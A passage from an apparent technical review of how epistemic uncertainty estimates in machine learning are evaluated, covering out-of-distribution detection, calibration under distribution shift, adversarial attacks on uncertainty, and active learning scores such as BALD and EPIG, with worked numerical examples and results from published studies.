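Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01 and there is one training point. The epistemic variance is 0.01 at that point, 0.64 one length scale away (the distance that sets how quickly similarity falls) and above 0.999 three length scales away. The variance starts high everywhere and falls only near data. The sum in the formula also resembles a standard estimate of how densely the training inputs lie around x, so high variance indicates an unusual input.

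Henning and colleagues stress that this does not hold for every kernel. The kernels that correspond to very wide neural networks lack the two properties that make it hold, a constant prior variance and a similarity that depends on distance.

### Unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well

An input can be unfamiliar without being difficult. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used STL-10, another collection of photographs, as one of its unfamiliar sets. Nine of the ten classes in STL-10 also occur in CIFAR-10. A network that correctly labels a ship from STL-10 may have almost no regret, but OOD detection still rewards a high uncertainty estimate for that ship.

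Inputs from new classes cause a different problem. If a network can only choose between animals and vehicles, a photograph of a house number has no correct label. The network's labels then have no true conditional distribution, so there is no regret to compare the estimate with. The tester instead requires high uncertainty on such an image, which seems reasonable but isn't based on a measured quantity.

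*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) excludes OOD detection from its evaluation of epistemic uncertainty for a similar reason, arguing that the test conflates two phenomena that need not be correlated. It still reports detection results for readers who want them, but not as evidence about the estimate's quality.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose an ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is 0.10 nats on a familiar image and 0.40 nats on an unfamiliar one. Dividing every estimate by 100 changes these values to 0.001 and 0.004 nats but keeps all the images in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. At least one of the two sets of estimates must be badly wrong as a measure of regret, so OOD detection cannot establish that an estimate is calibrated.

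Temperature scaling is a common example of such a change. With two labels, it can lower a confidence of 0.99 to 0.82 and a confidence of 0.9 to 0.68, but it never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence. It can therefore improve or worsen calibration without affecting detection. With more than two labels, the order can change somewhat.

AUROC also doesn't depend on which familiar input received which estimate. It is computed by comparing each score in the familiar collection with each score in the unfamiliar one, so shuffling the scores among the familiar inputs leaves it unchanged, even though the shuffled estimates contain no information about which familiar inputs have high regret. AUROC therefore doesn't measure how well the estimates predict errors on ordinary data, which matter to most users of a deployed model.

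### The optimal detector

The best possible detector does not estimate regret at all. Suppose a detector may flag at most 5% of familiar images. Flagging a kind of image uses up some of this allowance, in proportion to how common that kind is among familiar images. It also catches unfamiliar images, in proportion to how common that kind is among them. The detector catches the most by flagging the images with the highest ratio of the two first:

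optimal score(x) = p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

Here p_ood(x) and p_id(x) are the probability densities of x among unfamiliar and familiar inputs. Paplhám and colleagues derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that the ratio is optimal at every allowance. The ratio therefore has the highest possible AUROC.

The labels do not appear in the ratio, so replacing every training label with a random one would change the true conditional distribution, the trained network and its regret, but not the optimal detector. The ratio also depends on which unfamiliar collection the tester chose, which has no effect on what the network has learned.

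A small example shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose a network has learned to classify sketches perfectly, because outlines are enough to tell its classes apart, but it makes errors on blurred photographs:

| Kind of image | Share of familiar images | Share of unfamiliar images | Ratio | Regret (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photograph | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.01 |
| Blurred photograph | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.15 |
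| Sketch | 0.05 | 0.60 | 12 | 0 |

Scoring images by the ratio gives an AUROC of 0.89 for OOD detection. An estimate that equals the true regret on every image has an AUROC of 0.34, which is worse than chance, so anyone who judged estimates by OOD detection would reject one that has no error.

In a regression example from Paplhám and colleagues where every relevant quantity is known, the optimal detector rejects inputs where training data are sparse, while the optimal score for regret rejects inputs where the true curve oscillates too fast for the model to fit. The difference also appears with real methods, whose rankings by detection and by regret are almost uncorrelated on CIFAR-10H.

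Even a perfect model of the familiar inputs does not give the ratio. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with familiar inputs from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio increases steadily with x, so the optimal detector flags the largest values and has an AUROC of 0.92. A detector that flags inputs with a low density under the familiar curve has an AUROC of 0.86, because it treats −2 and 2 alike although −2 is almost certainly familiar. This second detector would do better with a wrong model of the familiar inputs, centred far below zero, because the inputs with low density would then be those with large x.

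The same effect appeared with real features from an ImageNet network. The network's internal features were modelled with one Gaussian cluster per class, and the fitted shape of the clusters was then gradually replaced with a round one. The model described familiar images less and less accurately, but OOD detection improved at every step.

### Label uncertainty and unfamiliarity

Most OOD detectors use a classifier's uncertainty about which of its labels is correct. Li and colleagues argue that this differs from uncertainty about where the input came from, and they tested cases where the two diverge.

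ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many photographs show several objects. A network should be uncertain whether to label a picture of both a desk and a computer "desk" or "computer", even if it was trained on thousands of similar pictures. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes that do not occur in the training data. Detectors using scores such as the highest predicted probability and the entropy of the prediction distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

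Detectors also often accept unfamiliar images as familiar. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, on photographs of textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of pictures of plants and animals. They set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images. Detectors that used the highest predicted probability as their score missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average. The miss rate ranged from 45% for the largest network on iNaturalist to 83% for a small one on ImageNet-OOD. Detectors that used three other scores calculated from the networks' outputs also missed more than 60% on average. Photographs of striped textures were particularly hard to detect, because the networks were as confident about them as about familiar images.

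These scores measure total uncertainty, so the results are not direct evidence against estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Henning and colleagues recommend using disagreement between models to detect unfamiliar inputs, to avoid confusing them with ambiguous ones. But disagreement does not help when all the models confidently give an unfamiliar image the same label.

Such errors are likely when training does not require a network to learn the features that would reveal an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' internal features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, had an AUROC of 0.537. Training other networks on the same three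 classes would not require them to learn the difference between cats and dogs either, so all the members of an ensemble might well predict "cat".

Li and colleagues built an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, to find out how well those features could distinguish the two at best. Practical detectors can't be trained this way because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's AUROC was still more than 0.05 below a perfect score, even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might extract more from the same features.

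Practical detectors did much worse than the oracle, partly because most features are irrelevant to any given detection problem. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful feature directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector rose by more than 0.10 on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist. Good performance on one unfamiliar dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on others.

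### Good detection with a poor estimate

Evidential networks show that a method can detect unfamiliar inputs without estimating epistemic uncertainty correctly. Their reported uncertainty depends mainly on a penalty that the user chooses, and it hardly falls as training data increase. Yet many published evaluations found that they detect unfamiliar inputs well. Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential methods succeed at such tasks despite their poor estimates and are better understood as OOD detectors.

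The formula given earlier for the best possible output helps explain this. With two classes and a penalty strength λ of 0.01, the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution always add up to 102 on familiar inputs, whether the network has seen a thousand examples or a million. This sum determines how narrow the distribution is. If the sum is lower on unfamiliar inputs, it can be used to detect them, but its value on familiar inputs doesn't indicate how much the network has learned.

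Some early evidential methods include unfamiliar examples in the training data and teach the network to output a flat distribution for them. Good detection of similar examples then shows that this training worked, but it is not evidence that the network can estimate its epistemic uncertainty.

Training a network for detection can also make its predictions worse. Li and colleagues trained one network normally on CIFAR-10 and another with outlier exposure, which trains the network to give all classes equal probability on a separate set of images. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the unfamiliar collections, but accuracy fell by more than 10% on new versions of the familiar classes, such as corrupted photographs.

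Evidential methods do not always detect OOD inputs well, either. In the ImageNet benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, they were among the worst at detecting images from iNaturalist and the texture collection. Hofman and colleagues count this as further evidence for the critiques of evidential methods. The result fits those critiques, but good detection would not have refuted them.

### Unlimited data

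Li and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds against using epistemic uncertainty for detection. They say that with unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes on every input, including unfamiliar ones. Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty could not then detect unfamiliar inputs.

They showed this with a network trained on ImageNet. They kept its features fixed and trained a new last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Laplace approximation to represent uncertainty about that layer's weights. As they added training data, the distribution over the weights narrowed and OOD detection performance fell, approaching that of an ordinary network with a single set of weights.

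The argument holds when the familiar data completely determine a model's parameters. Suppose a model estimates the slope of a line through the origin from observations at inputs between 0 and 1, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. With 300 observations, the standard error of the slope is about 0.1, so the prediction at x = 100 has a standard error of about 10. With three million observations, these values fall to 0.001 and 0.1, so the prediction has little uncertainty even though x = 100 is far from all the training data.

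That certainty is correct, even at an unfamiliar input, if the true function is a straight line everywhere. If the function bends after x = 1, the uncertainty estimate is far too low, but no amount of data between 0 and 1 would show this. The model does not include uncertainty about whether the line continues. Henning and colleagues make a similar point with a model that allows only two functions, which differ at every input, so data from any one region are enough to rule out one of them everywhere.

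The argument fails for a model that is flexible enough. Suppose each input is a coin with its own unknown bias, and the biases are independent under the model. A million tosses of one coin determine its bias almost exactly but leave the uncertainty about every other coin unchanged. Epistemic uncertainty therefore vanishes only for familiar inputs, so it remains a good detector of OOD inputs however much data the model is trained on.

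Whether a Gaussian process stays uncertain outside an interval where it has unlimited data depends on its kernel. With an exponential kernel, which allows rough functions, unlimited data between 0 and 1 still leave 86% of the prior variance at a point one length scale outside that interval. The RBF kernel allows only extremely smooth functions, so unlimited data on any interval would in principle determine the function everywhere. In practice, uncertainty far from the data stays high for any realistic number of observations.

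Neural networks probably lie somewhere between the line and the coins. Many different settings of the weights fit the same training data but can disagree elsewhere, so a network can be certain about familiar inputs without being certain about all others. The experiment by Li and colleagues does not settle this, because it used a linear layer on fixed features, which closely resembles the straight-line model. Flexibility alone is not enough, though. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) found that exact Bayesian inference with common network priors does not necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs well.

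A Bayesian model's uncertainty far from its training data depends heavily on assumptions made before training. An OOD detection test therefore partly measures whether those assumptions suit the unfamiliar inputs the tester chose.

### Calibration under distribution shift

When the inputs change but the labels keep their meaning, as with blurred photographs of the usual classes, researchers can compare confidence with accuracy directly. Suppose a network has 90% accuracy and 90% average confidence on clean photographs, but on blurred ones its accuracy falls to 60% and its average confidence to 80%. The drop in confidence may be enough to detect that the inputs have changed, but confidence is still 20 percentage points too high.

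Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, carried out the first large comparison of this kind. For images, they applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity, and calculated the ECE for each of the 80 combinations. The table gives the median and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the combinations exceed:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
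|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Calibration on ordinary test images did not guarantee calibration on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling worked well under mild corruption, but its error rose sharply as the corruption increased, and the ensemble was clearly better under heavier corruption. In a separate experiment on advertising data, calibration under shift was slightly worse with temperature scaling than without it, with a median error of 0.113 against 0.097.

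Temperature scaling also gave the highest entropy of any method when the CIFAR-10 networks classified house numbers. A tester who looked only at uncertainty on unfamiliar images might have preferred it to the ensemble. But higher entropy on these images does not necessarily mean better detection, because temperature scaling can raise the entropy on familiar images too, and Ovadia and colleagues compared entropy histograms, not AUROC values.

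Postels and colleagues provide a clearer case in their study of deterministic methods, which run one network once per input and often measure uncertainty by how unusual the network's internal features are for that input. One of these methods, DCU, trains the network to recognise altered copies of the same image, which encourages it to keep detailed features. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and treats inputs whose features are far from these distributions as uncertain.

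They compared the methods' AUROC on two tasks. One was to detect unfamiliar images, and the other was to distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones on corrupted CIFAR-10 images:

| Method | Detecting house numbers | Detecting CIFAR-100 images | Finding errors on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCU | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.794 |
| SNGP | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.850 |
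| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.866 |

DCU was the best detector on both unfamiliar collections but the worst of these four at finding errors. Dropout had the lowest AUROC on house numbers and the highest on errors. DCU's network was more accurate (94.5% on clean images, against 88.5% for dropout), which could explain part of the difference, since its errors may have been harder to spot. But DCU also scored well below dropout on a second measure designed to reduce the effect of accuracy (0.706 against 0.829).

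Postels and colleagues explain that features contain a lot of information about an image that is irrelevant to whether the prediction is correct. They call OOD detection model-agnostic because a method can do it well without taking the predictive model into account. Finding that model's errors requires taking the model into account.

The gap can be much larger under realistic shifts. Postels and colleagues also had networks label every pixel of simulated driving scenes as the time of day and weather changed. The uncertainty score of one feature-based method, DDU, had an AUROC of 0.467 for finding wrongly labelled pixels, slightly worse than random guessing. An ordinary network's entropy had an AUROC of 0.854.

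These results are all called "calibration", but they measure only how well uncertainty ranks errors. Most deterministic methods do not output probabilities, so their values cannot be compared with observed frequencies. Good results on this test, like good results on OOD detection, therefore do not show whether the estimates are the right size.

The networks in both studies are old, and most of the shifts were artificial. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) extends the comparison to natural shifts in several kinds of images. It combines five training methods for improving calibration with ten corrections applied after training. It also includes classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models, for which the earlier findings might not hold.

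### Detection as a goal in itself

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is useful regardless of what it shows about epistemic uncertainty. A hospital that uses a network to read chest X-rays needs to know when someone submits an X-ray of a knee. The network can't make a sensible prediction for that image, so its regret doesn't matter, and a high AUROC on realistic examples is the evidence the hospital needs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared epistemic measures based on three different losses and found that mutual information, the one based on the log loss, was the best at detecting inputs unlike CIFAR-10. The paper appropriately uses this result to justify mutual information only for detection, and warns that the result may depend on the kind of shift and the set-up.

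The test can also expose an uncertainty estimate that stays low on every input. Ovadia and colleagues trained several kinds of network on handwritten digits, then showed them letters. Most of the networks gave confident predictions, although no digit could be correct. If users rely on confidence to decide when to check a prediction, 99% confidence that a letter is a 7 is a serious fault, and no test on digits would have revealed it.

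A poor detection result is less informative when the network can classify the unfamiliar inputs correctly, as the example with sketches shows. Before blaming the estimate, a tester should check whether the network makes more errors on those inputs. If the inputs are labeled, this takes little extra work, and the tester can use the same labels to check calibration. Researchers can also report a direct test alongside detection. For example, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) reports standard detection results for credal sets, with a caveat that cites Li and colleagues, and also measures how often the predicted sets contain the true distribution.

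If detection is the goal, an uncertainty estimate may not be the best tool. Li and colleagues recommend methods that try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Adding a class for "anything else" is the obvious approach, but it works only if the training examples for that class resemble the unfamiliar inputs that later turn up. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

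## What adversarial robustness shows about an uncertainty estimate

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail, usually too slightly for a person to notice. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, show a photograph of a frog that a network labels as a deer or a bird after such changes. Studies of uncertainty under attack use the word "robust" for three different claims:

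- Robust predictions: the model still gives attacked inputs the right label.
- Attack detection: the uncertainty estimate rises on attacked inputs, so users can reject them.
- Robust uncertainty: an attacker who targets the estimate itself cannot change it much, for example by making the network confident about an unfamiliar image.

Robust predictions and attack detection can conflict. If an alteration leaves the content of a photograph unchanged, the true conditional distribution stays the same. A model that still predicts correctly then has low regret, and its epistemic uncertainty should stay low. Kopetzki and colleagues argue that predicting correctly is a better goal than detection when alterations are meaningless. In their results on handwritten digits, one evidential network, PriorNet, still labelled 97.4% of moderately altered digits correctly, yet its uncertainty separated them from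 unaltered digits with a score of 0.971 (the area under the precision–recall curve, where 0.5 was chance). That counts as excellent attack detection, but the uncertainty estimate rose on inputs that the network classified almost as well as before.

### Why a good estimate might expose an attack

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) makes the best-known argument for using attacks to judge epistemic uncertainty. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and Smith and Gal hypothesize that adversarial images lie outside it. The training data do not constrain the model there, so different plausible settings of its weights should give different predictions, and the mutual information should be high. Ordinary entropy should work less well because it is also high for natural but ambiguous images.

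One test used photographs of cats and dogs, with uncertainty estimated by Monte Carlo dropout. Against one attack, mutual information detected altered images with an AUROC of 0.73, while entropy scored only 0.07. The network was therefore usually more confident about altered images than about unaltered ones. Flagging unusually confident predictions instead would have given an AUROC of 0.93, but only because the confidence was so badly wrong.

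In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found several errors in the published code for these results, including faulty cropping of the noisy images used as a control. After they corrected the errors, detection was no better than random, and mutual information had no advantage over total uncertainty.

Smith and Gal had themselves pointed out that mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so an attack that produces a confident prediction also forces the epistemic estimate down. Suppose that after an attack, a model gives a clear photograph of a cat a probability of 0.99 for "dog" and 0.01 for "cat". The log-loss regret is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats, but the entropy is only 0.056 nats, so the epistemic estimate is at most 0.056. The test reveals a real error here, since the label is known and the estimate is far below the regret, but only at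 an input that the attacker chose.

Gal and Smith (2018) give the strongest version of the argument in a companion paper, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. They prove that a certain kind of ideal Bayesian network cannot be confidently wrong on any input. The network's output changes continuously, so its prediction stays correct and confident in a small region around each training image and each harmless variation of it, such as a shifted copy. Outside these regions, the ideal network has high epistemic uncertainty by definition. If "confident" means a probability above 0.9, this uncertainty must be at least 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 0.9 prediction. Entropy is at least as large as epistemic uncertainty, so every prediction outside the regions lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

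The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows mostly from its definition, which requires high uncertainty at every input outside the regions. Gal and Smith make clear that they have not proved that such a network exists. The theorem also does not guarantee robust uncertainty, because an attacker could still make the network uncertain about a photograph that it had classified correctly.

### Averages and worst cases

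Calibration is an average over naturally occurring inputs, while adversarial robustness depends on the worst input an attacker can reach. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

A model that always reports the class frequencies is calibrated but uninformative, and it can't be attacked because its output doesn't depend on the input. A model that always reported 99% for "cat" would also be impossible to attack, but it would be badly calibrated.

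Real networks can come close to this. Kopetzki and colleagues added random noise to many copies of an image, classified each copy as familiar or unfamiliar, and took the majority verdict, which is guaranteed not to change under any alteration up to a certain size. At the highest noise level, PriorNet treated everything as familiar, so its verdict was guaranteed correct for 100% of familiar photographs and 0% of house numbers. PostNet, an evidential network that estimates how densely the training data lie around an input, had the opposite result, 0% and 100%, so neither network's stable verdicts helped distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

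Conversely, an estimate can be accurate on nearly all inputs and still be easy to attack. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker may raise each number by one brightness level or leave it alone, there are about 10⁹²⁵ versions of the photograph. Suppose the estimate is badly wrong on only one version in a trillion. Random testing would almost certainly miss them all, but there are about 10⁹¹³ of them, and an attacker who knows the network can search for one.

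Gal and Smith compared random and deliberate changes to artificial images of three digits. Random noise changed an ordinary network's label for 3% of the images, while an attack of the same size changed it for 97%. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the attack succeeded on only 32%. However, random noise changed 23% of the labels, so HMC handled noise much worse than the ordinary network did. This fits Izmailov and colleagues' finding that HMC does poorly on corrupted photographs.

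### Bayesian networks under stronger attacks

HMC, which had appeared robust, failed under stronger attacks. Feng and colleagues tested all three claims on handwritten digits, using HMC and three approximations to the Bayesian posterior that need less computation. To test attack detection, they mixed ordinary digits with an equal number of attacked ones. To test robust uncertainty, they mixed ordinary digits with attacked photographs of clothing, which the networks had not seen in training. Both tests use selective prediction, and the score is the accuracy on the accepted inputs, averaged over rejection rates. A perfect estimate would score 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst possible one 12.5%.

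| Method | Accuracy, ordinary digits | Accuracy, attacked digits | Detecting attacked digits | Detecting attacked clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% | 60.2% | 47.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 27.3% | 20.0% |
| Variational inference over weights | 99.2% | 0.6% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Variational inference over functions | 99.3% | 0.6% | 17.5% | 15.5% |

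An ordinary network had 1.1% accuracy on attacked digits, so the Bayesian methods gave no protection. Without an attack, all four methods scored about 84% at detecting clothing, which is close to perfect. Under attack, the three approximations did far worse than random rejection, which means they mostly rejected the ordinary digits.

Feng and colleagues describe every method as failing to detect attacks, but HMC stayed somewhat above chance on digits. It fell below chance, to 41.3%, on a harder set of clothing images. HMC, the method closest to the exact posterior, lost the least, which gives the original argument a little support. But its network had only about 100,000 weights, and the attack may have been less effective against it.

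Weak attacks have misled researchers before. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested a detector based on the variance of dropout predictions. The detector caught 96% of the digits altered by two older attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary digits, but only 75% of those altered by a stronger attack. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

The choice of attack also affects which uncertainty measure looks best. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), measures of epistemic uncertainty were worse than the others at detecting a simple attack and better at detecting a stronger one. *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) found that uncertainty rose on attacked recordings, but only entropy worked reliably for every kind of network, and mutual information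 did worse. The gap between measures was even larger for PostNet on CIFAR-10 under the largest attack, where its detection score was 0.312 with one standard measure of the Dirichlet distribution's spread and 0.807 with mutual information. Kopetzki and colleagues overlook the second figure when they conclude that no measure detects these attacks. Since the order of the measures changes so easily, detecting attacks well is poor evidence that a measure captures epistemic uncertainty.

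### Attacks on the estimate itself

Kopetzki and colleagues also attacked the uncertainty estimates of four evidential networks directly. The networks had to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs, which were familiar, from house numbers. The attacker altered only the familiar photographs, to make them seem unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC for attacks of increasing size:

| Network | No attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
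|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 0.870 | 0.719 | 0.563 | 0.302 | 0.202 | 0.097 |
| PriorNet | 0.624 | 0.482 | 0.359 | 0.138 | 0.036 | 0.003 |
| DDNet (learns from an ensemble) | 0.870 | 0.760 | 0.636 | 0.293 | 0.061 | 0.004 |
| EvNet (standard evidential network) | 0.880 | 0.691 | 0.517 | 0.246 | 0.155 | 0.042 |

An attack of size 0.2, spread evenly over the photograph, changes each pixel value by about one brightness level out of 255. It brought two of the networks close to chance at using uncertainty to tell familiar photographs from house numbers. Under larger attacks, the photographs nearly always had higher uncertainty than the house numbers. Altering the house numbers instead had a similar effect. Training on attacked images made the predicted labels more robust in most cases, but it did not make attacks easier to detect.

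These networks probably had poor epistemic estimates even before the attack, as the comparisons with retrained models showed, but methods with a better reputation failed too. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) trained several networks on CIFAR-10 and altered images of house numbers to make the networks confident about them. The networks rejected any image for which no label reached a probability of 0.9. SNGP, the network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer, rejected 90% of the house numbers before the attack and 2% after it. The rejection rate fell from 53% to 43% for a deep ensemble, and from 98% to 90% for an ensemble trained on attacked images.

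The ensembles faced a weaker version of the attack than SNGP did, so this does not show that they are more robust. The ordinary ensemble's rejection rate also rose to 76% when Zeng and colleagues allowed larger alterations, a clear sign that the attack on it was far from the worst possible. An attacker allowed to make large changes can still make small ones, so the true worst-case rejection rate cannot rise as the limit grows.

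More recent work targets the whole predictive distribution. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents attacks that can steer both a Bayesian model's prediction and its uncertainty, whether the model predicts numbers or labels.

Their simplest test case shows that an attack can succeed even when the uncertainty estimate is correct. The outcome averages −x₀ + 2x₁, with noise of standard deviation 1, and the model learns this line from 700 examples by exact Bayesian inference. At the input (0, 0), the average outcome is 0. An attacker who wants a prediction of 3 reports the input as (−0.6, 1.2). The model then predicts about 3, with an epistemic standard deviation of only about 0.05. That small uncertainty is correct for genuine inputs of (−0.6, 1.2). The prediction is wrong because the attacker changed the reported input without changing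 the outcome, as a loan applicant does by overstating their income. Estimating uncertainty more carefully from honest data would not detect this change.

### When robustness matters

Robustness still matters if someone has a reason to manipulate the inputs, because good average performance on natural data doesn't guarantee good performance on manipulated data. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should become uncertain in extreme weather. If an attacker can make it confident again, its good calibration on ordinary roads doesn't help. A network that sorts a laboratory's own microscope images faces no such attacker, so low robustness is a weak reason to reject its uncertainty estimates.

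Where attacks are plausible, an evaluation should separately report accuracy and the performance of the uncertainty estimate under attack, along with calibration and informativeness on ordinary data. The attacks should target both the label and the estimate, since a model may withstand attacks on one but not the other. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), for example, tests Bayesian networks against attacks on accuracy and attacks that raise entropy, and also reports the log loss.

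Calibration error on attacked inputs is harder to interpret. With ten classes, the most likely label always has a probability of at least 0.1. If accuracy falls to 0.6%, as it did for HMC, the top-label calibration error is at least 0.094, even if the network gives every class equal probability. Each attack also exploits the weaknesses of one network, so two models' calibration errors under attack are measured on different inputs.

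An evaluation should report results for several attack sizes, with random noise of the same size as a control. Feng and colleagues recommend increasing the attack size to check whether the model eventually fails, and looking for faults in the attack if it does not. The evaluation should also report how many ordinary inputs the model rejects at the chosen threshold, because a model that rejects every input also rejects every attack.

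## What active learning shows about an uncertainty estimate

Labels cost money. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, cite a 2021 price of $6.40 for accurately marking out the parts of a single image. Active learning tries to reduce this cost by letting the model choose which inputs people label. It starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled inputs, then repeats three steps:

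1. Train the model on the labelled set.
2. Score every input in the pool, for example by the model's epistemic uncertainty.
3. Have people label the inputs with the highest scores, and add them to the labelled set.

Using active learning to judge an uncertainty estimate assumes that labelling the input with the highest epistemic uncertainty helps the model most, which is often false. Testers label the inputs with the highest estimated uncertainty, measure the model's accuracy after each round, and compare it with the accuracy from labelling random inputs. They conclude that the estimate is good if this improves the model fastest, because epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data could reduce. *When Active Learning Fails* (Dale, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a successful campaign as empirical evidence that the estimates are meaningful, especially when it beats random selection.

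### The best single label

Let R(D) be the expected loss of a model trained on the labelled set D, averaged over the inputs it will meet in use. The best input to label next is the one with the highest expected error reduction (EER):

EER(x) = R(D) − average of R(D with x and its label y added)

The average is over the labels that x could receive, weighted by their true probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues trace this score to a 2001 paper by Roy and McCallum. The expected loss at any input is the unavoidable noise plus the regret. A new label does not change the noise, so the noise cancels:

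EER(x) = average over all inputs x′ of (regret at x′ now − expected regret at x′ after retraining)

The regret at x itself is only one term in this average, and it counts only in proportion to how often x occurs. Suppose a clinic can pay for one more diagnosis, and each diagnosis improves predictions only for patients of the same kind:

| Kind of patient | Share of patients | Regret now (nats) | Regret after one label | Fall in average regret |
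|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disorder | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| Common complaint | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0030 |
| Pattern the network cannot represent | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Active learning with a perfect estimate of regret would select a patient with the rare disorder, even though diagnosing a patient with the common complaint helps six times as much. The third kind of patient has high regret because of the network's limits, so no label can reduce it.

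Nobody can compute the EER exactly for a large network. With 49,000 unlabelled images and ten possible labels, choosing one image would require retraining the network 490,000 times and knowing the true label probabilities. Finding the best set of images to label is harder still, and choosing the best single image each time does not always produce that set.

### Information about weights or about predictions

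Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) scores an input by the mutual information between its label and the network's weights. This mutual information is the epistemic term of the entropy formula, and for a Bayesian predictor it equals the expected log-loss regret at that input. BALD is the optimal score for choosing one input to label if the goal is to learn as much as possible about the weights, but most people who use neural networks want good predictions.

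*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows with a Gaussian process that labels can provide a lot of information about a function but almost none about the predictions a user needs. Suppose a user needs predictions only for inputs between 0 and 1, but labels 100 points at 100, 200 and so on up to 10,000. Each label provides about 0.35 nats of information about the function, so the total is about 35 nats, but almost none of it concerns the inputs between 0 and 1. If the user moves the points further out and adds more of them, the total grows without limit while the information about inputs between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

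Their alternative, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), measures how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the predictions the user needs:

EPIG(x) = average over target inputs x\* of (entropy of the label of x\* now − its expected entropy after seeing the label of x)

The target inputs come from the distribution on which the model will be used. EPIG is the mutual information between two labels, so it depends on the model's joint predictions. Bickford Smith and colleagues also show that maximising EPIG minimises the log loss expected after the new label, under the model's current predictions. EPIG is therefore close to expected error reduction, but it uses those predictions in place of the true probabilities and does not require retraining the model for every candidate.

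Bickford Smith and colleagues trained a Gaussian process on up to 50 labelled points chosen from a pool of 100,000. BALD did far worse than random choice because it tended to choose points at the extremes, while EPIG did well. Although the pool came from the same distribution as the test data, BALD got worse as the pool grew because a larger pool contains more extreme points. Both scores used the same kind of model and the same approximation to its posterior, yet a tester would have judged the model's uncertainty useless with BALD and useful with EPIG.

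### Testing the argument with better estimates

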